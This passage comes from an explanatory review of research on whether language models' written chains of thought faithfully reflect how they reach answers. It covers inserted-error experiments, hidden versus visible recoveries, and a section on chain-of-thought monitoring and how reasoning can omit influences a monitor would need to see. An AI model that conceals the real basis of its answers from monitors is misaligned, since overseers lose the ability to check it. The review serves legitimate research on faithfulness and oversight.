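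The models tested were Google's Gemma-2-9B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult tasks, mostly in logic and language. Accuracy was measured with written reasoning, before any edit to that reasoning.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
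|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-distilled | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
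| DeepSeek-distilled | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-distilled | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more often on the datasets where the model is less accurate. Jia and Mu conclude that a chain of thought goes from decorative to "load-bearing" as a task gets harder for the model.

GSM8K was the only dataset with numerical errors, so the type of error could have caused the difference. Jia and Mu therefore ran a matched comparison on Gemma between easy arithmetic (GSM8K) and hard arithmetic (the multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard). These are the error propagation rates.

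| | Easy arithmetic | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal error | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The size of a numerical error hardly mattered. Even errors that only added 1 to a number propagated 6.1% of the time on GSM8K and 68.1% of the time on the hard arithmetic. For Llama, numerical errors propagated about 12% of the time on the easy task and 78% on the hard one.

Jia and Mu also compared subjects within MMLU, where every question has four options and the errors are of the same kinds. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma scored 93%, to 53.7% in global facts. In college mathematics, where Gemma scored 36%, propagation was 52.2%. They consider this their cleanest evidence because the format can't explain the differences.

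Gemma also followed early errors more often than late ones. Across the datasets, it followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% of those halfway through and 22.5% of those three quarters through. An early error has more steps to spread through, and propagation rose from 19.7% with one or two steps remaining to 41.0% with nine or more. A late error also comes after most of the correct work. He and colleagues found that when they kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. So changing a late step may have little effect because the model already has what it needs in the earlier text, even if it used the original step in the ordinary run.

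The DeepSeek-distilled model is an exception to the pattern. It is more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K, which fits the pattern, but on GSM8K it follows fewer errors than Llama despite being less accurate. Jia and Mu suggest that its training made it better at checking itself. However, they inserted errors only into the numbered steps it writes after thinking at length. By then the model had probably reached an answer, which it could repeat whatever the later steps contained.

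### Is it difficulty?

Jia and Mu report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained deviance in Gemma's error propagation, and the type of error for 0.8%. Deviance measures how poorly a statistical model fits the data. The 98.8% is a share of only the deviance that their statistical model explains, which the paper's counts imply is about 11% of the total. Most of what determines whether a particular error spreads is therefore still unexplained.

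The difficulty scale is also cruder than the percentage suggests. Jia and Mu ranked the datasets themselves, with GSM8K as the easiest, followed by MMLU, most of BIG-Bench Hard and finally multistep arithmetic. They give no accuracy for multistep arithmetic, so we can't check that it is the hardest of these for Gemma, though grouping it with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard only lowers difficulty's share to 97.1%. More seriously, the ranking captures everything that differs between the datasets, including the subject, the form of the answer and the length of the chain. Error type has a small share overall, but on multistep arithmetic, numerical errors propagated over three times as often as verbal ones.

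The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the scoring program misread some correct answers. Human annotators checked a random sample of 25 continuations from that dataset and found error propagation in 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. The order of the three datasets did not change after this check.

Another concern is that Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model first answered correctly, and on a four-option test some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose Gemma guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer. Then its 36% in college mathematics consists of about 15 points of knowledge and 21 points of luck, so nearly 60% of the questions they kept were lucky guesses. In high-school psychology the share is below 3%. Almost any edit, even a harmless rewording, might change a lucky answer, and the change would look like error propagation. This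 could explain part of the spread across subjects.

Jia and Mu have some evidence that models took up the inserted content. Words found only in the corrupted version of a step appeared more often in continuations labelled as error propagation than in silent bypasses. But the evidence is weak on MMLU, where luck is the greatest concern, because the shares were only 3.8% and 1.9%.

Finally, two of the three models are ordinary chat models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the third is smaller. The gradient may differ in today's strongest models, especially those that check their work at length.

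### Able to do without it, or doing without it?

Even if difficulty fully explains the gradient, that doesn't show that models ignore their reasoning on easy tasks. Jia and Mu attribute the 94.5% bypass on GSM8K to arithmetic shortcuts, in which Gemma reaches the answer without using the corrupted text. They did not measure Gemma's question-only accuracy, and evidence from other models makes this interpretation doubtful.

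These models find GSM8K easy with a chain but hard without one. When Ariel and colleagues forced their panel of models to answer without a chain, the answers were right only about a quarter of the time. If Gemma is similar, it could answer without a chain at most 29% of the GSM8K questions that it solves with one, far below 94.5%. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* found that models can usually answer MMLU questions without reasoning, yet Gemma followed errors almost six times as often on MMLU as on GSM8K. If surviving an error mainly meant answering straight from the question, we would expect Gemma to follow errors more often on GSM8K.

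A more likely explanation for GSM8K is that the model redoes the damaged calculation as it continues. Jia and Mu argue that forcing a continuation, instead of asking for the answer in a new turn, prevents the model from deriving the answer again from the question. But the question is still in the model's context. In their illustration of self-correction, the model writes that "the problem says she buys 3, not 7", and the 3 can only have come from the question. The model could also use the 3 without mentioning the correction.

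Even a perfect measurement of question-only accuracy would not show whether the model bypasses the corrupted step when the step is there to read. All three explanations of an unchanged answer need a route around that step, but high question-only accuracy shows only that such a route is available. Similarly, someone who knows that 12 × 7 is 84 may still read the 84 off the page.

Easy tasks also make errors easier to detect. A model that can work out 12 × 7 without the written step can also tell that 94 is wrong. As a task gets easier, we should therefore expect more written steps that the model doesn't use, more successful corrections, and more cases where the model could reach the answer either with or without the written step.

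The matched comparison can illustrate this. If we ignore redundant routes, errors propagate at a rate of c(1 − k), where c is the share of steps the model uses and k is the chance that it catches an error.

| Assumption | Easy arithmetic (3.9%) | Hard arithmetic (64.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| It uses every step (c = 1) | It catches 96% of errors | It catches 36% of errors |
| It never checks (k = 0) | It uses 4% of steps | It uses 65% of steps |

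Both rows fit the data exactly. In the first row, the chain matters as much on the easy task as on the hard one, and only the model's ability to catch mistakes differs.

One of Garcia's results shows that a model can be influenced by a written chain of reasoning even when it could have answered without one. On 60 synthetic problems, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered 23% correctly from the question alone, 80% with a full chain, and 3% with the first third of the chain corrupted. So on at least 20% of the problems, it could answer correctly from the question alone but gave a wrong answer after reading a corrupted chain. The sample is small, and the corrupted text conflicted with the question, so the result doesn't show what the model does in an ordinary run.

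The same inference underlies the claim that larger models reason less faithfully, which is based on how often their answers agree with and without reasoning. Bentham and colleagues found that a corrected version of this measure closely follows accuracy. They suggested that capable models may store in their parameters the information that a chain of thought spells out, and so could predict the answer without being told to write the steps. But they rejected the idea that a more accurate model automatically has less faithful reasoning.

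The link with accuracy is partly arithmetic. By the bound above, a model that scores 96% both with and without reasoning must give the same answer at least 92% of the time, however it uses its chain, and is therefore rated unfaithful by this measure. Bentham and colleagues proposed a more direct test: finding the parameters that hold the information in a step, disturbing them, and checking whether the answer gets worse than when random parameters are disturbed. The later study that made models forget individual reasoning steps used a similar idea.

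### When the reasoning is necessary

If a model often answers correctly from the question alone, the role of the chain remains unclear, so researchers might do better to study tasks where question-only accuracy is close to zero. This matters for monitoring, in which a person or another model reads a chain of thought to look for misbehaviour. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued that monitoring works when the task requires the chain, and in their experiments it worked almost perfectly. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues summarize the reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). Earlier demonstrations of misleading chains, they write, used tasks that the models could do without reasoning, so the chain could have been a rationalization of an answer the model already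 had.

Bürger and colleagues agree that the distinction matters but find it too coarse. A model may need its chain of thought to reach an answer without needing it for every consideration that affects the answer. For example, it might have to convert laboratory values in writing but could then take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass, without mentioning it.

They tested this mainly on Qwen3-8B, with tasks such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions. They counted the chain as necessary if the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without it. To find out whether a detail such as the patient's sex mattered, they sampled at least 1,000 chains with that detail in the prompt and at least 1,000 without. Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of correct diagnoses with and without the detail. Then

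R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the detail influenced. With invented numbers, if the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, the detail must have helped in at least a fifth of its correct answers.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason, though the model could not have reached these diagnoses without a chain. Both lower bounds depend on the assumption that adding the detail to the prompt doesn't make the model more likely to reach the correct diagnosis without being influenced by that detail. Calling the omission a monitoring failure also requires assuming that the detail was important enough to mention.

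The model might have used these details only after it had finished reasoning. To check, Bürger and colleagues took chains written without the detail and, once the model had settled on an answer, inserted the detail into the prompt without changing the chain. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come from the details changing what the model wrote in the chain, even though the chain did not identify them as the cause.

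Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is meant to detect, which is probably what Emmons and colleagues tested. Their experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, but they show that a model can depend on a chain that leaves out part of the reason for its answer. If an experimenter corrupted a laboratory value in one of these chains and the diagnosis changed, the change would count as evidence of faithfulness in the inserted-error test, but the influence of the patient's sex would remain hidden.

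## Corrections that are written down and corrections that are not

After an inserted error the model goes on writing, so the easiest way to learn more about an unchanged answer is to read the continuation and check whether the model wrote that something was wrong. In the pens example, it might follow "12 × 7 = 94" with any of these:

- "94 − 30 = 64." This is error propagation.
- "Wait, 12 × 7 is 84, not 94. 84 − 30 = 54." This is explicit correction.
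- "84 − 30 = 54." The answer is right, and the model doesn't comment on the error.
- "94 − 30 = 54." The answer is right, but the written arithmetic is not.

The last two are silent recoveries, a term that describes only the text. The model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down, the written steps may have had no effect on the answer, or the model may have reached the answer by a redundant route.

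### Sorting recoveries by hand

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) based an experiment on this kind of reading in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They objected to the general assumption that any recovery is a sign of unfaithfulness, because a model might explicitly identify and correct the error.

They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 70B on four sets of arithmetic word problems: MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K. For each model and dataset, they sampled 300 chains of thought that led to the correct answer. They changed a number in each chain, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They checked by hand that following the error would give a wrong answer, so a right answer meant that the model had recovered. Three undergraduates then labelled the continuations.

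Yee and colleagues call a recovery faithful if the text gives a valid argument for the answer, whereas faithfulness usually concerns the process that produced the answer. They count a recovery as faithful if the model comments on the error, redoes the calculation, or writes the correct value directly after the wrong one. They count it as unfaithful if the correct value reappears with no sign of how the model recovered it, or if the model first writes something incoherent. "Visible" and "hidden" are clearer names for the two groups.

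A model can visibly recover without making an explicit correction, since only one of the three kinds of visible recovery requires a comment. For example, a model that writes "12 × 7 = 84" right after "12 × 7 = 94" has visibly recovered, even if it doesn't mention the discrepancy. The continuation "84 − 30 = 54" is harder to classify, because the 84 could count as either the correct value written directly after the error or a value that reappears without explanation.

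### Three experiments

The first experiment varied how noticeable the error was. The experimenters added either 1 or 101 to the same number in the same chain. In the pens example, the total for 12 boxes of 7 would become 85 or 185 instead of 84, and 185 is more obviously wrong.

The second experiment used small errors (off by at most 3) and gave the model more reason to expect an error. One version added typos to the earlier text by replacing ten characters, none of them digits. Another expanded the usual opening, "Let's think step by step", with a reminder to notice and fix any mistakes.

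This table shows visible and hidden recoveries as percentages of all responses, averaged over the four datasets.

| Condition | GPT-4 visible | GPT-4 hidden | Claude visible | Claude hidden | Llama visible | Llama hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of +1 | 55 | 21 | 3 | 61 | 4 | 44 |
| Error of +101 | 87 | 10 | 2 | 87 | 16 | 73 |
| Small error, ordinary text | 57 | 20 | 3 | 65 | 4 | 56 |
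| Small error, typos | 71 | 15 | 1 | 98 | 3 | 65 |
| Small error, reminder | 64 | 18 | 15 | 60 | 8 | 50 |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error. Typos also helped all three, especially Claude 3 Opus, whose recovery rate rose from 68% to 99%. The reminder had a smaller effect on GPT-4 and Claude, and no detectable effect on Llama's recovery rate.

The third experiment used only GPT-4 and varied how easily the model could find the right number. A copying error changes a number that has already appeared correctly, such as the 7 pens per box. A calculation error changes a newly derived result, such as the 84. A propagated error changes a derived result in two places, so the text seems to confirm the wrong value.

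| Type of error | Visible | Hidden | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 66% | 31% | 97% |
| Calculation | 57% | 20% | 77% |
| Propagated | 17% | 25% | 42% |

Repeating the error greatly reduced visible recoveries but not hidden ones. Hidden recoveries rose from 23% to 36% on ASDiv and from 21% to 41% on SVAMP.

Other models recover less reliably. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) covers models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 excluded, inserted errors lowered success rates by an average of 62 percentage points. The drop was 78 points for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 42 for larger ones. When ordinary models recovered, some gave no explanation, and others wrote things like "the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%".

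### Are there two mechanisms?

Yee and colleagues interpreted their results using the logic of dissociation, borrowed from psychology and neuroscience. If a brain injury destroys one ability and spares another, the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms. Likewise, if a change to the text affects visible and hidden recoveries differently, different mechanisms may produce them. Yee and colleagues concluded that language models have two modes of reasoning, one that produces text a person can follow and another that reaches conclusions through internal processes the text doesn't fully capture.

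The results differ between models, which complicates this conclusion. Larger errors halved GPT-4's hidden recoveries but made them much more common in Claude and Llama. Yee and colleagues write that whatever increased faithful recoveries decreased unfaithful ones, and vice versa, but in Llama larger errors increased both. Some of the dissociations are also weak. The effects of the typos on visible and hidden recoveries did not differ significantly for Llama. The difference was significant for GPT-4, but only when the hidden group included incoherent continuations.

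A single recovery mechanism could also produce these patterns. Let s be the chance that the model recovers, and v the chance that a recovery is visible in the text. Then

visible = s · v

hidden = s · (1 − v)

For GPT-4, the larger error raised the recovery rate, s, from 76% to 97% and the visible share of recoveries, v, from 73% to 90%. Hidden recoveries became rarer even though the model recovered more often, because a larger share of its recoveries were visible. The ratio of visible to hidden recoveries is v / (1 − v), which doesn't depend on s. A change in this ratio therefore shows that v changed, but not that a different process found the right number.

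The effect of the reminder to look for mistakes fits this simpler account. In Llama, the reminder barely changed s, from 60% to 58%, but doubled v, from 7% to 14%. It may mainly have changed what the model wrote about its recoveries.

### What a more noticeable error can tell us

The first experiment helps to distinguish between the three explanations of an unchanged answer, whether or not there are two mechanisms. If the model silently corrects errors, hidden recoveries should be more common after an error of 101 than after an error of 1, because the larger error is easier to notice. If the step is decorative, the size of the error should make no difference.

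Claude's hidden recoveries rose from 61% with the small error to 87% with the large one. Since both errors went into the same chains, we can calculate a minimum number of cases in which the step was not decorative. Claude's total recovery rate rose by 24.5 points, so in at least 24.5% of chains it answered wrongly after the small error but recovered from the large one. Visible recoveries account for at most 2 of those points, which leaves at least 22.5% of chains in which the recovery from the large error was hidden. These chains make up at least a quarter of Claude's hidden recoveries from large errors. The same calculation gives about a third for Llama. In these cases the written number evidently could affect the answer, even though the model didn't write down a correction. The remaining hidden recoveries could still have any of the three explanations.

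This is evidence against decorative steps, but it doesn't distinguish silent correction from redundant routes. If a model has already worked out 84 by another route, a written 85 might override it where an absurd 185 would not. The typos give no clue about which number is wrong, so Claude's jump to 99% may mean that it relied less on the text in general, rather than that it got better at spotting the error. GPT-4's success with copying errors is also ambiguous, because it could often take the right number straight from the question without using the corrupted step.

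The effect of size may also depend on the task. Jia and Mu found that size hardly mattered for Gemma, even on hard arithmetic, where there was plenty of room for improvement. But their largest edit doubled a number and added 3, which changes a small number less than adding 101 does. A word problem about pens also suggests roughly how large the numbers should be, unlike a bare arithmetic expression.

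### Errors that models make by themselves

A model may treat an inserted error differently from its own mistakes. Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty chains of thought that GPT-4 had written without interference. In seven, a calculation error spread through the chain. In six, the model tried to skip steps, which resembled the hidden recoveries in their experiments. They considered this preliminary evidence that similar errors and recoveries occur naturally.

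*Faith and Fate* (2023) introduced the term "restoration error" for a correct value that the model derived from an incorrect computation. High rates of these errors on some tasks suggested memorization, because a model that has memorized an answer can output it even when its earlier steps are wrong.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) searched for restoration errors, which are wrong steps that a model later corrects without acknowledging it. They tested leading models of the time, without inserting any mistakes, on about 23,000 problems from GSM8K, the competition problems in MATH, and the mathematics and physics parts of MMLU. Other language models selected the solutions with correct final answers and checked them for these errors.

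In one problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number in the basket y and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if the basket is empty. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140, without mentioning the earlier equation. This could be a silent correction, but the model might also have represented the problem correctly all along and written the first equation badly.

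The team also searched solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for university students. A judge model answered nine yes-or-no questions about each step, including whether it corrected an earlier error and whether the solution acknowledged the correction. The researchers read the 59 closest matches themselves and found nine cases of unfaithful reasoning. To check for false alarms, they applied the same method to 245 correct solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and only one came close to meeting the criteria.

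On a 1997 Putnam problem, an experimental Gemini model calculated a side length of 22. In the next line it gave the correct answer, 28, which appears nowhere in the preceding work. The model had probably memorized the answer from its training data. Arcuschin and colleagues found that almost all restoration errors occurred on problems the models could have seen in training (known as contamination). Their search therefore provides little evidence that models silently repair their own mistakes on unfamiliar problems.

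Arcuschin and colleagues had few problems that they considered uncontaminated. These came from the 2024 Putnam, which had 12 questions, and from recent programming contests. With so few new problems, we would expect most cases to come from the old ones even if memorization played no part.

### A boundary that moves with the instructions

Yee and colleagues used human annotators because they could not get a language model to label recoveries accurately. Jia and Mu, who had over 20,000 continuations to label for their study of task difficulty, used keyword rules together with a judge model, Claude Haiku. They then tested how much the labels depended on the judge's instructions.

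The judge used four different sets of instructions to label the same 15,336 continuations in which Gemma had not followed the error. The share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions. The number of error propagations necessarily stayed the same, because the judge did not relabel the continuations in which Gemma had followed the error.

Much of the disagreement concerns models that use the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Jia and Mu define self-correction as explicitly detecting the inconsistency, but the instructions behind their main results also count implicit corrections. In one of their examples, the corrupted step gives "not True" as True. Gemma then evaluates "not True and False" as "False and False" and answers False, which is a bypass under their definition but a self-correction under the instructions. Jia and Mu write that the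 distinction depends on whether the model processed and rejected the claim or never attended to it, which the text doesn't show. In this example, the final answer doesn't show whether the model followed the error either, because "True and False" is also False.

The self-correction rates also vary in ways that are hard to attribute to the model. On GSM8K, 21.8% of continuations were labelled as self-corrections when Jia and Mu doubled a number, but only 0.4% were when they doubled it and added 3. The two edits are nearly the same, so the labelling probably explains much of the gap.

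People agreed much more often once they had written criteria. Two annotators independently labelled 500 continuations without seeing the original labels. They agreed on 97.4% of them, and on all of them when the question was only whether the error had propagated. Of the 119 continuations originally labelled as self-corrections, they labelled 86 as silent bypasses. Their labels matched the judge model's 84% of the time under its strictest definition of correction, and 63%, 49% and 20% of the time under the other three sets of instructions. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so agreement across the full dataset may be higher.

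Two studies' labels can't be compared if their criteria differ, even if each study applies its own consistently. If a continuation recalculates 12 × 7 = 84 without comment, Yee and colleagues classify it as a faithful recovery, while Jia and Mu's definition makes it a silent bypass. On GSM8K, Yee and colleagues report faithful recoveries from calculation errors in 52% of GPT-4's responses, while Jia and Mu report self-corrections in 1.6% of Gemma's. The two models may behave much more alike than these figures suggest.

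Research on hints has the same problem. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a misleading hint had changed a model's answer, and used three automatic methods to check whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The measured acknowledgment rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. One Qwen model ranked first out of 12 for faithfulness under the most lenient method and seventh under the strictest. Much of the disagreement came from whether a method accepted a mention of the hint as enough or also required the model to treat it as a reason for its answer.

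### What the text can establish

An explicit correction is good evidence that the model registered the error. If it writes that 12 × 7 is "84, not 94", the 94 must have influenced what it wrote. But the correction doesn't show that the written 84 would have caused the answer in an ordinary run, because the model may have had another way to reach the answer.

If the model only writes "84 − 30 = 54", all three explanations remain possible, because each could produce exactly this text. Better annotators or clearer instructions would therefore not help distinguish between the explanations.

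A model may also detect a mistake without mentioning it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal values whether its chain of thought was correct. The classifier scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one that used only surface features of the text scored 0.59. The models' stated confidence was almost as high for wrong chains (4.55 out of 5) as for correct ones (4.87). The classifier may have partly detected how hard the questions were rather than particular mistakes, but the models' internal values clearly contained information about errors that their stated confidence hardly reflected.

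## How reasoning models recover from errors

Most of the models discussed so far write a few sentences and then answer. A reasoning model first writes a long stretch of thinking and then a shorter response, so it has far more room to recheck a bad step. After an inserted error, some of these models still give the right answer almost every time. The text they write after the error often suggests that they are using their reasoning, even though their answers alone would suggest that they ignore it.

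### What the training rewards

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the chains of thought of another model trained that way. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the attempts with correct final answers more likely. In the pens example, the model gets the full reward if it writes 94, rechecks it and ends at 54, but no reward if it carries the 94 through to 64. Training can therefore reward recovery even if nobody shows the model how to recover. The reward is the same whether or not the model writes the correction down.

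Some methods train recovery directly. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trained two DeepSeek-distilled models on examples of fixing their own mistakes. These models did better on hard problems than models trained only on correct answers, and used phrases such as "reconsider" more often. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains a model by having it continue from the start of a failed attempt. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning improved recovery where imitation training had levelled off. It also found that distilled models inherited their teacher's weaknesses at recovering, even when trained only on its correct chains.

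### Seven edits to a model's own reasoning

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition math problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. Every model had already solved every problem, so a wrong answer after an edit is unlikely to be due to lack of ability. They cut each model's own chain of thought 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, made one of seven edits and sampled eight continuations.

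They focus on majority robustness, the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations are right. In math it was close to 100% for most models and edits, and generally lowest after paraphrasing. The measure is lenient because a model that has an 80% chance of being right on each attempt gets at least five out of eight right 94% of the time. The paper shows majority robustness only in graphs, but its tables appear to give the share of individual continuations that were right. These are the averages across the nine models in math.

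| Edit | All positions | 10% through | 90% through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct next step written by another model | 97% | 96% | 99% |
| Wrong next step | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| False mathematical fact | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Random characters scattered through a step | 95% | 93% | 97% |
| Paraphrase of the chain so far | 92% | 86% | 96% |
| Wikipedia paragraph in place of a step | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Opening sentence of reasoning on an unrelated topic | 91% | 86% | 93% |

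The first row is a control, since it also adds a step the model did not write. In the unrounded figures, a wrong step lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points more than a correct one.

The recovery rate may be somewhat inflated. The model's own correct steps stayed in the text before the wrong step, and at least one step treated as wrong was correct. In the paper's main example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times that number, and the supposedly wrong step states this.

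The smallest model recovered worst. After a wrong step, 88% of its answers were right, compared with at least 94% for each of the other models. The gap widened when von Recum and colleagues inserted five wrong steps in a row into logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63% after one error to 46% after five, while QwQ-32B's stayed above 99%. Recovery also depended much more on which model continued the chain than on which had started it. QwQ-32B had a majority robustness of 97% when it continued the smallest model's edited chains, but the smallest model had only 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's.

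Early edits generally did more harm, as Jia and Mu also found. In the most striking case, EXAONE-Deep-32B answered correctly after 99.5% of wrong steps but only 49% of the time after an unrelated opening sentence placed 10% of the way through. Since that sentence affected its answers, the model can't have kept its answers after errors by ignoring all of its written reasoning, though it might still ignore particular steps.

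### Expressions of doubt

Von Recum and colleagues noticed that models often responded to an edit with phrases such as "Wait, no" or "let me check". They had a language model classify the 20 sentences after each edit by whether each implied that the earlier text was wrong or irrelevant. About 15% of sentences in unedited chains did. The rate rose sharply after every edit except paraphrasing and returned to normal within about five sentences. The rate was slightly higher in continuations that ended with the right answer.

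A model's doubt is evidence that something in the text affected it, but the cause may not be an error. One model responded to a correct inserted step with "Wait, actually, that's correct". In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), 22–35% of reasoning models' self-corrections began without any overt error, and in some of these the model questioned reasoning that was already right. A model can also express doubt without fixing the error. *FoE* (2026) describes "fake corrections", in which a model changes the wording after a warning about an error but continues with the same faulty logic.

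To test whether doubt causes recovery, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each edit in the logic problems. This raised majority robustness by 21 points after an early unrelated opening, but by about one point or less after a wrong step or false fact, where most models had little room to improve. Forced doubt therefore helps models return from a digression, but there is less evidence that it helps them fix a mistake.

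*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) looked at models' own errors and found that reasoning chains containing a failure recovered 39 percentage points more often if they also contained self-correction. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), inserted expressions of uncertainty steered four ordinary open models away from errors they usually failed to notice. But the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the experimenters showed them where the error was.

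### Why a harmless edit can hurt

The paraphrase was meant to preserve the content of the reasoning, but it lowered accuracy by about five points more than a wrong step did. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to a loss of expressed doubt, and suggest that the models stopped checking their work and finished too early. Only 7% of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 8% of their own sentences. In seven of the nine models, the reasoning also became 22–62% shorter.

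Paraphrasing the first tenth of a reasoning chain did more harm than paraphrasing the first nine tenths. The influence of style fits this result better than a loss of information does, because a model that adopts the confident style early does more of its reasoning in that style, while a shorter paraphrase has less information to lose. A few paraphrases probably did lose information, since GPT-5.1 judged 93% of a sample of the math paraphrases equivalent to the originals.

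However, the link between shorter reasoning and wrong answers is less consistent. Paraphrasing shortened QwQ-32B's chains by 44% and EXAONE-Deep-32B's by 22%, but both models still answered correctly at least 99% of the time. Llama-Nemotron-8B's chains more than tripled in length, yet its accuracy fell to 89%, compared with 99% after a correct step from another model.

This result also makes changed answers harder to interpret. If an answer changes after an inserted error, the model may have followed the error, or the edit may have disrupted its usual way of working. In the 2023 experiment, paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals, so disruption was less of a concern.

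### What extra text shows

If a model took no account of a step, making that step wrong should not change what it writes next. Longer reasoning after an error would therefore be evidence that the model noticed the error. But a correct inserted step might also lengthen the reasoning, so we need to compare wrong insertions with correct ones. This table shows how much longer the reasoning became in von Recum and colleagues' experiment, not counting the inserted text.

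| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | +14% | +32% | +665% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 0% | +9% | +124% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | +5% | +20% | +57% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +9% | +18% | +158% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | +1% | +10% | +54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | +404% | +390% | +625% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | +5% | +14% | +159% |
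| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +6% | +9% | +53% |
| QwQ-32B | +8% | +16% | +167% |

Eight of the nine models wrote more after a wrong step than after a correct one, by 3 to 18 percentage points. This suggests that the inserted steps affected them and that they detected at least some of the errors. Phi-4's chains became about five times as long after either kind of step, so their length can't be used to tell whether it detected the errors.

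The Wikipedia column shows that length alone is a poor measure of error correction. Irrelevant text lengthened the reasoning far more than errors did, although it made no claim about the problem to correct. The average increase was above 200% wherever the text appeared, but two models account for much of this, and the other seven averaged about 110%. Part of the increase may come from models redoing the step that the Wikipedia paragraph replaced.

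The difference in average length between continuations of wrong and correct steps could come from a few very long continuations. It also doesn't show whether the model silently corrected the error or had a redundant route to the answer, and neither does the effect of larger errors in Yee and colleagues' experiment.

A model can also recover without any extra thinking. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, started a model's thinking with a passage containing an arithmetic error, such as "3 + 4 = 6", and compared the conclusion of its thinking with its final answer. In one case the thinking ended with the answer $20, but the response gave the correct $18. On GSM8K, three DeepSeek-distilled models recovered only in the final answer in 55–78% of cases, and within their thinking in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, recovered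 only in the final answer in 20% of cases, and within its thinking in 43%.

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the error internally. To rule out memorized answers, they repeated the experiment on unpublished problems. They also tested whether the models ignored their thinking and solved the problem again, first by hiding the question and then by making the response begin with "Based on my thinking above". The pattern persisted each time. But an error such as "3 + 4 = 6" still contains the 3 and the 4, so a model could redo the sum in its response without seeing the question or noticing the mistake.

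These recoveries were also rare when nobody inserted an error. When a model's own thinking reached a wrong conclusion, its final answer was nearly always wrong too. Many of those problems may have been too hard for the model, whereas it could easily redo the inserted sums.

### Digressions and whole wrong solutions

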